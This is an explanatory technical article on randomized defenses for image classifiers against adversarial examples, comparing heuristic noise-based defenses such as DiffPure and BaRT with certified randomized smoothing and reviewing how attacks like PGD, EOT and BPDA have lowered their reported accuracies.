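# Heuristic randomized defenses and certified randomized smoothing

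## Noise as a defense, and the two kinds of claim made for it

Heuristic randomized defenses and randomized smoothing both use random noise to protect a machine-learning classifier against adversarial examples. A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers in this field are deep neural networks, which learn the assignment from labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The change is often too faint for a person to see.

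Heuristic randomized defenses and randomized smoothing can look almost identical in code, but only smoothing comes with a proof. A heuristic defense uses randomness at prediction time, and the evidence for it is a set of attacks that researchers tried without success. Randomized smoothing runs a classifier on many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. The proof shows that no change to the input smaller than a computed size can alter that vote.

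### The attacker and the size of the change

Most of this literature assumes a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified defenses, describes this as the strongest kind of attacker. For randomized defenses, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) assumes the attacker knows the network, the defense and the distribution of its randomness, but not the specific random values it will draw. An attacker who knew those values in advance could treat the noise as a fixed part of the network.

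The attacker must also keep the change small, which calls for a measure of size. Write δ for the list of changes to the individual pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two measures, or norms, dominate:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, so an attacker limited by it can make a large change to a few values or a small change to many. The ℓ∞ norm limits the change to each value separately, regardless of how many values change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an ℓ2 change of 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale, ten pixels by 80 each, a hundred by 25, or a thousand by 8.

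The same distance represents very different changes in the two norms. A common ℓ∞ limit is 0.031, or about 8 steps in 255. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color pictures, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8 steps produces an ℓ2 change of about 1.7. For a 299 × 299 color photograph from ImageNet, a much larger collection, the ℓ2 change is about 16. A defense that works up to an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 may therefore not cover most of the changes that the ℓ∞ limit allows. Units also vary between papers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner normalize their ℓ2 distances by the number of pixels, so their figures are far smaller than those in the smoothing literature.

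### Gradient attacks, and what noise does to them

A network's loss is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the right class. Training adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from the original image x with true class y and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which is the direction in which the loss climbs fastest. The attacker takes a small step that way and, if the step has left the permitted region around x, moves back to the nearest point inside. Then the cycle repeats. Under an ℓ∞ limit, one step is

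x_{k+1} = clip( x_k + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x_k), y)) )

where L is the loss, f the classifier, α the step size, and the clip operation cuts each value back to within the limit. Another much-used attack, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, sets no fixed limit. It minimizes the size of the change plus a penalty for failing to change the class, and a constant c sets the weight of the penalty. In the judgment of Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, the choice between such optimizers matters far less than the decision to iterate at all.

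A defender can add fresh noise ε to the image before every prediction. An attacker who computes one gradient learns the slope for one particular ε, but the next prediction will use another. PGD's steps then go in inconsistent directions, and the attack may fail to find an adversarial example. That failure is weak evidence of robustness. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) noted that the highly variable gradients in their own noise-based defense make adversarial examples harder to find without making them rarer.

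The remedy came from a different problem. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted physical objects that a classifier would get wrong from many angles and in varying light. They chose a distribution of transformations (rotations, lighting, camera noise) and optimized the average result over that distribution instead of the result for one view. Their 3D-printed turtle came out as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. They named the method expectation over transformation (EOT). For a defense that adds noise, the transformation is the noise itself, and the attacker follows the gradient of the expected loss:

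∇ₓ E[L(f(x+ε), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(f(x+ε), y)] ≈ (1/m) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(x+εᵢ), y), for i = 1, …, m

The equality lets the attacker swap the gradient and the average. The approximation replaces the average with a mean over m fresh draws. The random parts of the m gradients largely cancel, with an error that shrinks like 1/√m, leaving the direction that worsens the classifier's performance under typical noise. Each step requires m gradient computations instead of one. Lecuyer and colleagues used 20 draws per step when they attacked their own defense.

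### Single draws, votes and the ideal classifier

Papers on noise defenses tend to write "the randomized classifier" for three different things.

A single-draw defense adds noise once, runs the network once and returns the answer. Send the same image again and the answer may change. A vote over n draws makes n noisy copies, runs an ordinary network, the base classifier f, on each and returns the most frequent class. It can change its answer too, though less often. The smoothed classifier g is the limit of that vote, the class that f is most likely to return under the noise:

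g(x) = argmax_c P(f(x+ε) = c), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here argmax_c picks the class c with the highest probability, and N(0, σ²I) is independent Gaussian noise on every input value, with standard deviation σ, the noise level. Although g is defined using noise, it is deterministic and gives each image exactly one answer. Nobody can compute that answer exactly when f is a neural network, so in practice it is estimated by a vote over n draws of the noise.

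Suppose there are two classes and f classifies 60% of noisy copies of an image correctly. A single-draw defense then misclassifies the image on 40% of queries, a vote over 11 draws on about 25%, and a vote over 101 draws on about 2%. The smoothed classifier g is always right. If an attacker shifts the image so that the share of correct answers from f drops to 40%, the order reverses, and g is always wrong while the single-draw defense is still right on 40% of queries. That advantage matters little if the attacker can resend the image, since one wrong answer may be enough.

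Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, saw this reversal in an experiment. Under weak attacks, averaging over 50 draws beat a single draw by about 8 percentage points. Once the average ℓ2 change exceeded roughly 0.93, averaging did worse than a single draw. They conjectured that by then most of the noisy copies were on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

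This distinction affects what can be proved. The claim "no change within radius R alters the answer" is either true or false of g at a given image. One can only state probabilities for a single-draw defense, and an evaluator has to decide whether one wrong answer in ten queries counts as a successful attack. The guarantees of randomized smoothing therefore concern g, and a separate statistical argument accounts for the difference between g and the sampled vote. Lecuyer and colleagues explain that, in their version, the only uncertainty in the certificate comes from the sampling, and more draws can make it arbitrarily small.

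### Upper bounds and lower bounds

True robust accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right under every change of size less than r. It would be the ideal measure of a defense, but there are far too many changes to check.

An attack settles some inputs and leaves others open. Where it finds a change that fools the classifier, the input certainly does not count as robust. Where it finds none, there may still be one. The share of inputs that a particular attack leaves correctly classified is the empirical robust accuracy, and it can only equal or exceed the truth. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) stresses that this score refers to a fixed set of attacks. A certificate works from the other end. It proves that no change within a certified radius alters the answer, so an input that is correctly classified and has a large enough radius certainly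 counts. An input without a certificate remains open, because, as Li and colleagues point out, either the classifier is fragile there or the method of proof is too loose. The share of inputs both correct and certified at radius r is the certified accuracy. Hence

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

In an invented example, a model classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly when no one attacks it. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the best known attack fools it on 180 of those, leaving 620, and a certificate covers 450. The model's true robust accuracy is therefore between 45% and 62%. If the true value were 54%, which nobody can observe, a stronger attack might lower the upper bound to 57% and a sharper proof might raise the lower bound to 50%, but neither could cross 54%. If the defense were heuristic, there would be no certificate, so the upper bound would still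 be 62% but the lower bound would be zero. We would know only that the model's robust accuracy is at most 62%, although a paper introducing such a defense would normally present that number as its achievement.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe the same imbalance in terms of the work each side must do. An attacker needs only one working attack to refute a defense, but a defender has to show that no attack can work. A certificate shows this for the changes it covers. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) criticize how researchers present certificates, but agree that the guarantees do not depend on the method of attack. They also observe that a classifier that returned the same class for every image would earn a certificate for all of them. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct answers.

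*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports both a lower bound on robust accuracy (certified accuracy) and an upper bound (accuracy under attack). Its certificate comes from a network design that limits how fast the output can change with the input, rather than from smoothing. The attack was AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), certified accuracy was 69.9% and accuracy under attack was 76.1%. The figures were 55.3% and 69.7% at 72/255, and 40.4% and 62.6% at 108/255. The gap therefore grows from about 6 points to 22, but it is not possible to tell from these results how much of it comes from loose proofs and how much from weak attacks.

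The two numbers bracket the true robust accuracy only if they use the same norm, radius and test inputs, and published comparisons do not always do so. A table in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack with certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of the same numerical value. It computes the attack accuracy over correctly classified samples only and the certified accuracy over all samples. The gap of up to 30 points between them therefore does not measure how loose the certificate is. The paper acknowledges both mismatches and reasonably calls the table a consistency check.

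Each smoothing certificate is based on sampled votes, so it has a small chance of being wrong, which the user sets in advance. Li and colleagues class smoothing as probabilistic verification and give 99.9% as a typical confidence level. Because of this chance of error, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* labels its main results "approximate" certified accuracy.

### From heuristic votes to a guarantee

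Voting over noise was proposed as a defense before there was a proof for it. Cao and Gong (2017) began *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* by taking a handwritten 0 from the MNIST dataset, making adversarial versions that a network read as each digit from 1 to 9, and sampling 10,000 random points from a small cube around each version. For most of the adversarial images, the network still classified a majority of the points as 0. In these cases, the attack had pushed the image just across the class boundary, and most of its neighborhood remained on the correct side.

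So they built a classifier that votes over 1,000 points drawn uniformly from such a cube, and made the cube as large as they could without losing accuracy on unattacked images. Test accuracy on those images stayed at 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, aimed at a chosen wrong class, had succeeded every time against the plain network. Its success rate against the vote fell to 0.2% on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10.

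Those low rates were due in good part to the attack. A vote over hard labels has no usable gradient, so Cao and Gong computed their adversarial examples on the base classifier and then tried them on the vote. The attack also looked for the smallest change that would work, which leaves the image right beside the boundary, where a neighborhood vote can restore the correct label. When they had the attack push further past the boundary, it succeeded 100% of the time on both datasets but needed 70% more noise on MNIST and 100% more on CIFAR-10. When they used the mildest setting that worked for each image, success stayed at 100% and the extra noise on MNIST fell to about 32% (an average ℓ2 change of 2.65 against 2.01). The vote did force these attacks to add more noise, but the MNIST estimate of how much more fell by over half within one paper, and none of the attacks targeted the vote directly.

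Liu and colleagues put Gaussian noise layers before every convolution layer (the layers that scan an image for local patterns), during both training and prediction, and averaged the network's output probabilities over 50 draws. Training with the noise was essential, because a network given noise only at prediction time dropped to about 20% accuracy even without an attack. They tested the defense against a Carlini–Wagner attack that accounted for the randomization. On CIFAR-10, with the attack's constant c at 0.03, their network kept 86% accuracy, compared with 48% for the best competing defense they tested and 9% for an undefended network. At c = 0.2, which tolerates larger changes, their network's accuracy fell to 35%. They also argue that training with noise roughly amounts to penalizing a loss that changes sharply with the input. However, the derivation drops higher-order terms and assumes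 a convex loss, and it does not give a radius within which an answer is safe.

Lecuyer and colleagues supplied a proof for a similar operation; Liu and colleagues called the two ideas very similar. The proof borrowed from differential privacy, a theory of how much the output of a randomized computation can shift when one record in a database changes. Treating pixels as records, Lecuyer and colleagues bounded how far an attacker can move the network's average scores. One of their ImageNet models had a certified accuracy of 59% against ℓ2 changes below 0.09. They also attacked this model with changes of ℓ2 size 0.5, and it still classified more than 60% of images correctly. The 59% guarantee holds for any attack below 0.09, including future ones. The 60% result describes only one attack, at a distance more than five times larger, where their proof gave no comparable guarantee.

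Cohen and colleagues later proved a larger radius for Gaussian noise, and their theorem holds for any base classifier, including a random one. It can therefore be applied to Liu and colleagues' older network, whose first noise layer adds Gaussian noise directly to the image. Everything after that layer can be treated as a random base classifier. If the network used a majority vote instead of averaging probabilities, it would have a provable radius around every image where one class leads the vote. The only earlier support for the network was its scores against attacks, which don't indicate how large those radii would be.

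## What attack experiments found about randomized defenses

Scores against attacks are most informative when the accuracy that a defense's designers reported is compared with the accuracy that remained after someone built a stronger attack. For randomized defenses, the second number is usually much lower, though not always zero. Evaluators have changed both the attacks and the scoring rules since the results from 2018 to 2024, but those results still matter because much of current practice is a response to them.

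### Three defenses from 2018

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defenses from the 2018 ICLR conference whose robustness against white-box attackers was claimed but not proven. Their attacks defeated six completely and one partly. Three of these seven defenses randomized the input or the network.

Xie and colleagues resized each 299 × 299 image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then padded it randomly with zeros to 331 × 331, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. Their strongest test optimized one change to the image against a small fixed set of these combinations, and the network still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it got right without an attack. They considered an attack over many more combinations computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used the EOT method, which draws new combinations at every step, and reduced accuracy to 0.0% within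 an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031. The older attack had overfitted to its fixed set. To rule out lucky draws, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as a success only if the defense got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

Guo and colleagues altered the image more heavily. One of their methods drops random pixels and fills the holes with a smooth reconstruction. Another, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. Their best defenses kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet. Neither operation has a usable derivative, so an attacker cannot directly compute how changing a pixel affects the result. Athalye and colleagues overcame this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real transformation to get the network's answer, but computes the gradient through a smooth substitute. Since the transformed image looks much like the original, the simplest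 substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. BPDA combined with EOT reduced the strongest of these defenses to 0% accuracy at the smallest change Guo and colleagues considered.

Dhillon and colleagues' method, stochastic activation pruning, puts the randomness inside the network. It randomly sets some of the values passed between layers to zero, with probabilities that depend on each value's size, and scales up the rest. They tested it against an attack that takes a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took repeated steps, averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step, and fixed a division by near-zero numbers that had made the gradients explode. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Accuracy at the larger limit was still below 10% when an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified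 the image in all ten of ten trials.

These attacks could not break every network. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples and uses no randomness at prediction time, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 0.031. Accuracy dropped sharply for defenses where earlier attackers had followed bad gradients.

### Barrage of Random Transforms

One possible response was to combine many transformations. In 2019 Raff and colleagues proposed Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which picks transformations from a large pool, such as blurs, noise, color changes, crops and JPEG compression, and applies them in random order. They reported robust accuracy 24 times that of adversarial training.

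In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT, because its designers could not release their code or weights, and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Raff and colleagues had used a form of BPDA in which a small neural network learns to imitate each transformation and supplies the gradient. Against the rebuilt BaRT, this attack lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 52.3%. Treating each transformation as the identity when computing gradients lowered it to 36.5%. Using true gradients for the differentiable transformations and imitation networks for the rest lowered it to 25.2%.

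The learned imitation therefore did worse than treating the transformations as if they had no effect. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the network cannot reproduce a crop, which may move pixels much farther across a 224-pixel image. The networks had also trained on untouched images, but during the attack they received images already altered by other transformations. The gradient also passes through several of these networks in a row, and one poor imitation can spoil it.

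Perhaps BaRT's designers had just chosen poor settings. To find out, Sitawarin and colleagues built the best defense of this type that they could. They used only transformations with exact gradients, tuned the strengths and probabilities by automated search, and averaged the network's output probabilities over many draws. They attacked it with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

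| Attack | Accuracy on Imagenette | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Baseline EOT attack | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| New attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

Approximation cannot explain these gaps, because the transformations all had exact gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues explain them by the variance of the gradients from one random draw to the next. If s² is a bound on that variance, then for a smooth and convex problem the attacker's error after T steps shrinks like

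1/T + s/√T

When gradients are noisy, the second term dominates, and halving s helps as much as taking four times as many steps. The formula is only a guide because a neural network's loss is not convex, but in their measurements the attacks with the least gradient variance were also the strongest.

The new attack differs from the baseline in three ways. First, it averages the network's raw class scores over the transformed copies, whereas the baseline averages the losses, and then it maximizes the gap between the highest wrong class's score and the correct class's score. Second, it gives more weight to gradients that flow through the network's skip connections, which carry information past whole blocks of layers, because those gradients are more consistent across random draws. Third, it combines several running averages of past gradients, so that noise from individual steps partly cancels.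 On Imagenette, the running averages alone lowered accuracy to 23%, the other two changes together lowered it to 51%, and all three lowered it to 6%.

AutoAttack did worst because its designers built it for deterministic networks. Each of its attacks usually stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image once. Against a randomized defense, that error may be due to one unusual random draw, in which case the search ends before it finds a change that fools the network on most draws.

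On CIFAR-10, the new attack beat the baseline attack by only four points, and the defense kept 29.9% accuracy. The remaining accuracy may reflect real robustness, but two adversarially trained networks without random transformations kept 45.3% and 46.9%. Adding adversarial training to the random defense raised its accuracy under attack to 41.3% on CIFAR-10 but only to 8.7% on Imagenette. Sitawarin and colleagues blame the weak attack used in training. They were limited to 50 attack steps per training example, while the attack needed more than a thousand before accuracy leveled off.

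### DiffPure and its re-evaluations

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, cleans an image with a diffusion model before an ordinary classifier labels it. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, learn to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure first adds enough Gaussian noise to hide a small adversarial change but not the picture itself, and the diffusion model then removes the noise. Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

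The weak point in DiffPure's original evaluation was again the gradient. An exact gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, and standard software runs out of memory storing the intermediate results. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead took gradients from a shortened process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from the shortened process. Accuracy also varied with the attack, at 63.60% under AutoAttack and 81.45% under BPDA.

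Later estimates did not fall steadily. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed exact gradients, added EOT, and obtained 55.96%. *ADBM* (2024) argued that earlier tests had used too few steps or draws. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) gave its own estimate of 45.83%. The most recent figure is 42.75%, from *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026).

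MEFA stores only the image and the noise at each denoising step, and recomputes the step when the gradient passes back through it. This keeps memory use from growing with the number of denoising steps but roughly doubles the computing time. Du and colleagues attacked 510 images with 100 attack steps and 20 draws per step, which took nine days for DiffPure. When they re-ran the original adjoint attack on 100 images, it lowered accuracy only from 93.33% to 91.67%.

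For a score near 45%, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points with 510 images and 6 points with 256, so estimates between 42% and 48% may not really differ. All of them show that 70.64% was far too high. On ImageNet, at a limit of 4/255, Du and colleagues lowered DiffPure's accuracy from a reported 40.93% to 22% with one classifier and from 44.39% to 34% with another, though they tested only 100 images. GDMP, a related defense that steers the denoising toward the input image, had a reported accuracy of 90.10% on CIFAR-10. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* measured 40.97%, and Lee and Kim measured 24.06%.

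### How many wrong answers make a successful attack

DiffPure, as Nie and colleagues proposed it, classifies each image using a single random draw. Suppose an adversarial image fools it on 10% of draws. A test with one draw will usually count the image as robust. With ten draws, the attack succeeds 65% of the time if one error is enough, but almost never if most of the draws must be wrong.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024; last revised 2026) applied several such rules to DiffPure on CIFAR-10, all with exact gradients. The table shows these results alongside two from Du and colleagues.

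| Evaluation | The attack succeeds if | Attack steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kassis and colleagues | a single draw is wrong | 10 | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | any of 20 draws on the final image is wrong | 20 | 30.86% |
| Kassis and colleagues | any of 10 draws is wrong, at any step | 100 | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | most of 10 draws are wrong | 100 | 39.45% |
| Du and colleagues | a single draw is wrong | 100 | 45.69% |
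| Du and colleagues | the average over 50 draws is wrong | 100 | 42.75% |

The rows do not all use the same classifier, but the 17.19% and 39.45% figures come from the same classifier and attack method. The 22-point gap between them is therefore largely due to different definitions of success.

The right rule depends on how people will use the defense. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing one random draw understates the danger from an attacker who can resubmit an image. A login system might block a user after ten failures, as Kassis and colleagues note, but a spammer can retry indefinitely. The majority rule applies to a different defense, which needs more computation because it purifies each input several times and takes a vote.

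Du and colleagues argue that an evaluation can also understate a randomized defense's accuracy. If the evaluator stops at the first wrong answer during the search, that answer may not recur when the attacker submits the image. They therefore save the adversarial image and score it again with new random draws. *DiffAttack* (2023), which introduced an attack on diffusion purifiers, reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues ran that attack and re-scored its images, accuracy was 55.49% on one new draw and 61.57% when they averaged over 50. Some of the increase reflects a better defense, since averaging over 50 draws also raised clean accuracy from 89.00% to 93.33%.

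Averaging over more draws can help or hurt the defender. Against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, going from one draw to 50 raised DiffPure's score from 70.00% to 77.65%, but against the stronger ℓ∞ attack it lowered the score by three points. As with any vote, averaging hurts once most draws are wrong. Averaging does make the result more repeatable. In three trials on the same 60 images, the one-draw scores ranged from 48.33% to 58.33%, and the 50-draw scores from 55.00% to 58.33%.

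Better attacks necessarily lower a heuristic defense's score only if the scoring rule stays the same. DiffPure's published scores have risen as well as fallen, partly because evaluators used different scoring rules.

### Other choices that move the score

Evaluators also disagree over how many random draws to average per gradient step, how many steps to take, how large to make them, how to get gradients through parts of a defense that are hard to differentiate, and which loss to maximize.

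Twenty draws per attack step is now common. Lee and Kim used that number, as did *NADD* (2026), which tests a newer purifier, while Kassis and colleagues used up to 128. Noisier defenses need more draws for an equally precise gradient. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, found that accuracy under PGD with EOT rose steadily as they injected more fresh noise at each denoising step, and concluded that randomness makes purification more robust. With a fixed number of draws, however, accuracy could also rise merely because the extra noise made the gradients harder to estimate. Liu and Wei argue that EOT cannot remove this gradient masking from diffusion purifiers at all, which is one reason to test versions with fixed random draws.

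The number of steps needed also varies widely. The attack on random transformations was still improving after hundreds of steps, but on one image that Du and colleagues tracked, the loss leveled off after about 20. Step size made little difference to their results on DiffPure, where accuracy was 41.76% with fixed step sizes and 42.75% with adaptive ones. It mattered more when they used BPDA against a purifier based on an energy-based model, which cleans an image through 1,500 small noisy updates. Accuracy was then 49.8% with fixed step sizes and 55.1% with adaptive ones.

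Bad gradients have caused much larger errors. On the same energy-based purifier, exact gradients reduced accuracy from 49.8% to 6.1%. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), the identity shortcut is a fair approximation for blurring and JPEG compression because they barely change an image, but a diffusion purifier substantially changes even a clean one. Liu and Wei's measurements fit this explanation. Their attacked CIFAR-10 images were, on average, about 1.1 from the clean originals in ℓ2 distance before purification and 3.6 after it.

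Programming errors can corrupt even gradients that should be exact. Kassis and colleagues found that rounding had probably made several earlier attacks use slightly different time steps in the forward and backward passes. A more serious error affected the test of MimicDiffusion, a defense that generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to steer the process. The gradient has to pass through the steering, which requires second derivatives that standard software does not compute by default. The original test therefore had no meaningful gradient, and MimicDiffusion scored 92.67%. After restoring the missing path, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% under a majority vote and 2.73% when a single wrong draw counted as a failure.

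Changing the loss mattered against random transformations but not against DiffPure. *DiffAttack* adds a term to the loss that pushes the intermediate images away from their usual path. With correct gradients, Kassis and colleagues got the same majority-vote score on CIFAR-10 with and without this term. On one ImageNet classifier, the attack was stronger without the term, leaving 32.8% accuracy compared with 42.2% with it.

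### What a score can support

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so a low score is stronger evidence of weakness than a high score is of robustness. Anyone can check a low score by running the defense again on the adversarial images that produced it, and those images will still work against that version of the defense whatever later experiments find. A high score may only mean that the attack was weak.

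Athalye and colleagues list some signs of a weak attack. A single large step may work better than many small ones, or an attack that doesn't use gradients may beat one that does. Random search may find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. An attack allowed to change the image by any amount may still fail on some images, even though it could replace the whole picture. Any of these signs shows that something is wrong with the evaluation, but an attack that shows none of them may still be much weaker than the best possible one.

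Evaluators often skip stronger attacks because they require too much computation, but that is a poor reason to trust a defense. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defense is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tested purifiers for detectors of fake speech. It used BPDA with EOT because exact gradients required too much computation. DiffPure had kept above 80% accuracy on images against the same combination. The paper also omitted one rival purifier from this test because each evaluation required three diffusion passes.

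A repaired defense also needs to be tested with a new attack. After re-evaluating DiffPure, Lee and Kim proposed an improved purifier. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) criticizes them for testing it only with the attack that had broken DiffPure and not designing one for the new purifier.

A score also applies only to the kind of change the attack allows. After the majority-vote tests, Kassis and colleagues dropped the ℓ∞ limit and looked for smooth changes that spread across neighboring pixels, using a learned measure of visual similarity to keep them faint. DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 3%, even with 128 draws per vote. The new changes can exceed the old limit, so this result does not refute DiffPure's ℓ∞ score, but it shows that the score is weak evidence of robustness to faint changes in general.

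Accuracy has also dropped under better attacks in newer applications. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defenses for AI agents that work from images of web-shop pages. Against an attacker who did not know about the defense, a lightweight noise transformation kept 39.6% accuracy and JPEG compression kept 40.0%. When the attacker knew the defense and optimized through it, accuracy fell to 12.1% and 8.3%, respectively. The test covered only 60 pages, and the interval around the 12.1% runs from 5% to 20%. The attack averaged only two noise draws per step, so a more thorough attack might push the 12.1% lower.

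## Experiments and theory on whether randomness itself adds robustness

Most randomized defenses transform or clean an image differently on every query. An attack experiment measures the combined effect of the transformation and the randomness, so its result does not show whether the defense would do as well with one fixed set of random draws. Several groups have tried to isolate what the randomness contributes.

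### Attacks that ignore the randomness

After attacks broke random defenses in 2018, evaluators widely assumed that attackers needed EOT, rather than ordinary gradient attacks, to get past such defenses. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption on five defenses that others had already broken with EOT. They took the original attack code, reduced the random draws to one per step, and otherwise changed only the number and size of the steps.

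| Defense by | Gradients computed with EOT | Attack success | Gradients computed without EOT | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Xie and colleagues | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Dhillon and colleagues | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Roth and colleagues | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

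The plain attacks worked almost as well as EOT, usually with far fewer gradient computations. An attack that takes hundreds of small steps gets a new random draw at each step, so the errors in its gradients partly cancel. EOT instead averages over several draws before each step. This gave a clear advantage only when the noise was heavy. Against Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, 100 steps of ten draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps of one draw.

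These defenses had too little randomness to stop even an attacker who ignored it. Gao and colleagues still do not recommend dropping EOT from evaluations, and two of the five attack success rates fell by more than a percentage point without it.

### Training a network to tolerate the noise

A designer could respond by adding more randomness. That lowers clean accuracy, so designers usually fine-tune the network on transformed images until it can classify them. Gao and colleagues argue that this step removes the protection. Let t_θ(x) be the image after a random transformation with draw θ. A network F that tolerates the transformation perfectly satisfies

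F(t_θ(x)) = F(x) for every draw θ and every image x

and an attacker who fools the plain network then fools the defended one too.

They tested this on Imagenette with up to six of BaRT's transformations. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise at levels of 0.3 and above, attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class almost never succeeded before fine-tuning. They succeeded much more often afterwards, though the noise still offered some protection.

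These success rates exclude images that already met the attacker's goal before the attack. If the attack accepts any wrong class, the excluded images are all those the network had already misclassified. A defense can therefore improve its score by misclassifying vulnerable images from the start. Gao and colleagues built a one-dimensional model in which this effect can be calculated exactly.

Each input in the model is a single number x from one of two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Within each class, x follows a normal distribution with mean equal to the class label and standard deviation 1. The best classifier returns the sign of x. An attacker may move x by up to ε, and the defense adds noise with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. In this example, ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

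Without a defense, the classifier is right on Φ(1) = 84.1% of inputs, and on Φ(0.5) = 69.1% under attack. Adding the noise moves the class averages to 2 and 0 and doubles the variance. The classifier's threshold is still zero, so it gets Φ(2/√2) = 92.1% of one class right but only half of the other, or 71.1% overall. Under attack, these accuracies fall to Φ(1.5/√2) = 85.6% and Φ(−0.5/√2) = 36.2%, which average 60.9%. Retraining moves the threshold to 1, midway between the shifted class averages, and gives an accuracy of Φ(1/√2) = 76.0% without an attack and Φ(0.5/√2) = 63.8% with one. Taking a majority vote over many draws then cancels the noise and restores the original classifier.

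| Stage | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct inputs that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Retrained on noisy inputs | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The noisy classifier gets fewer inputs right under attack than the undefended one, 60.9% against 69.1%. The noise still helps by the measure Gao and colleagues use, the surviving share in the last column, but only because clean accuracy falls by 13 points while accuracy under attack falls by 8. This apparent gain disappears as retraining and voting restore clean accuracy. Gao and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the surviving share always falls as the classifier becomes more tolerant of the noise.

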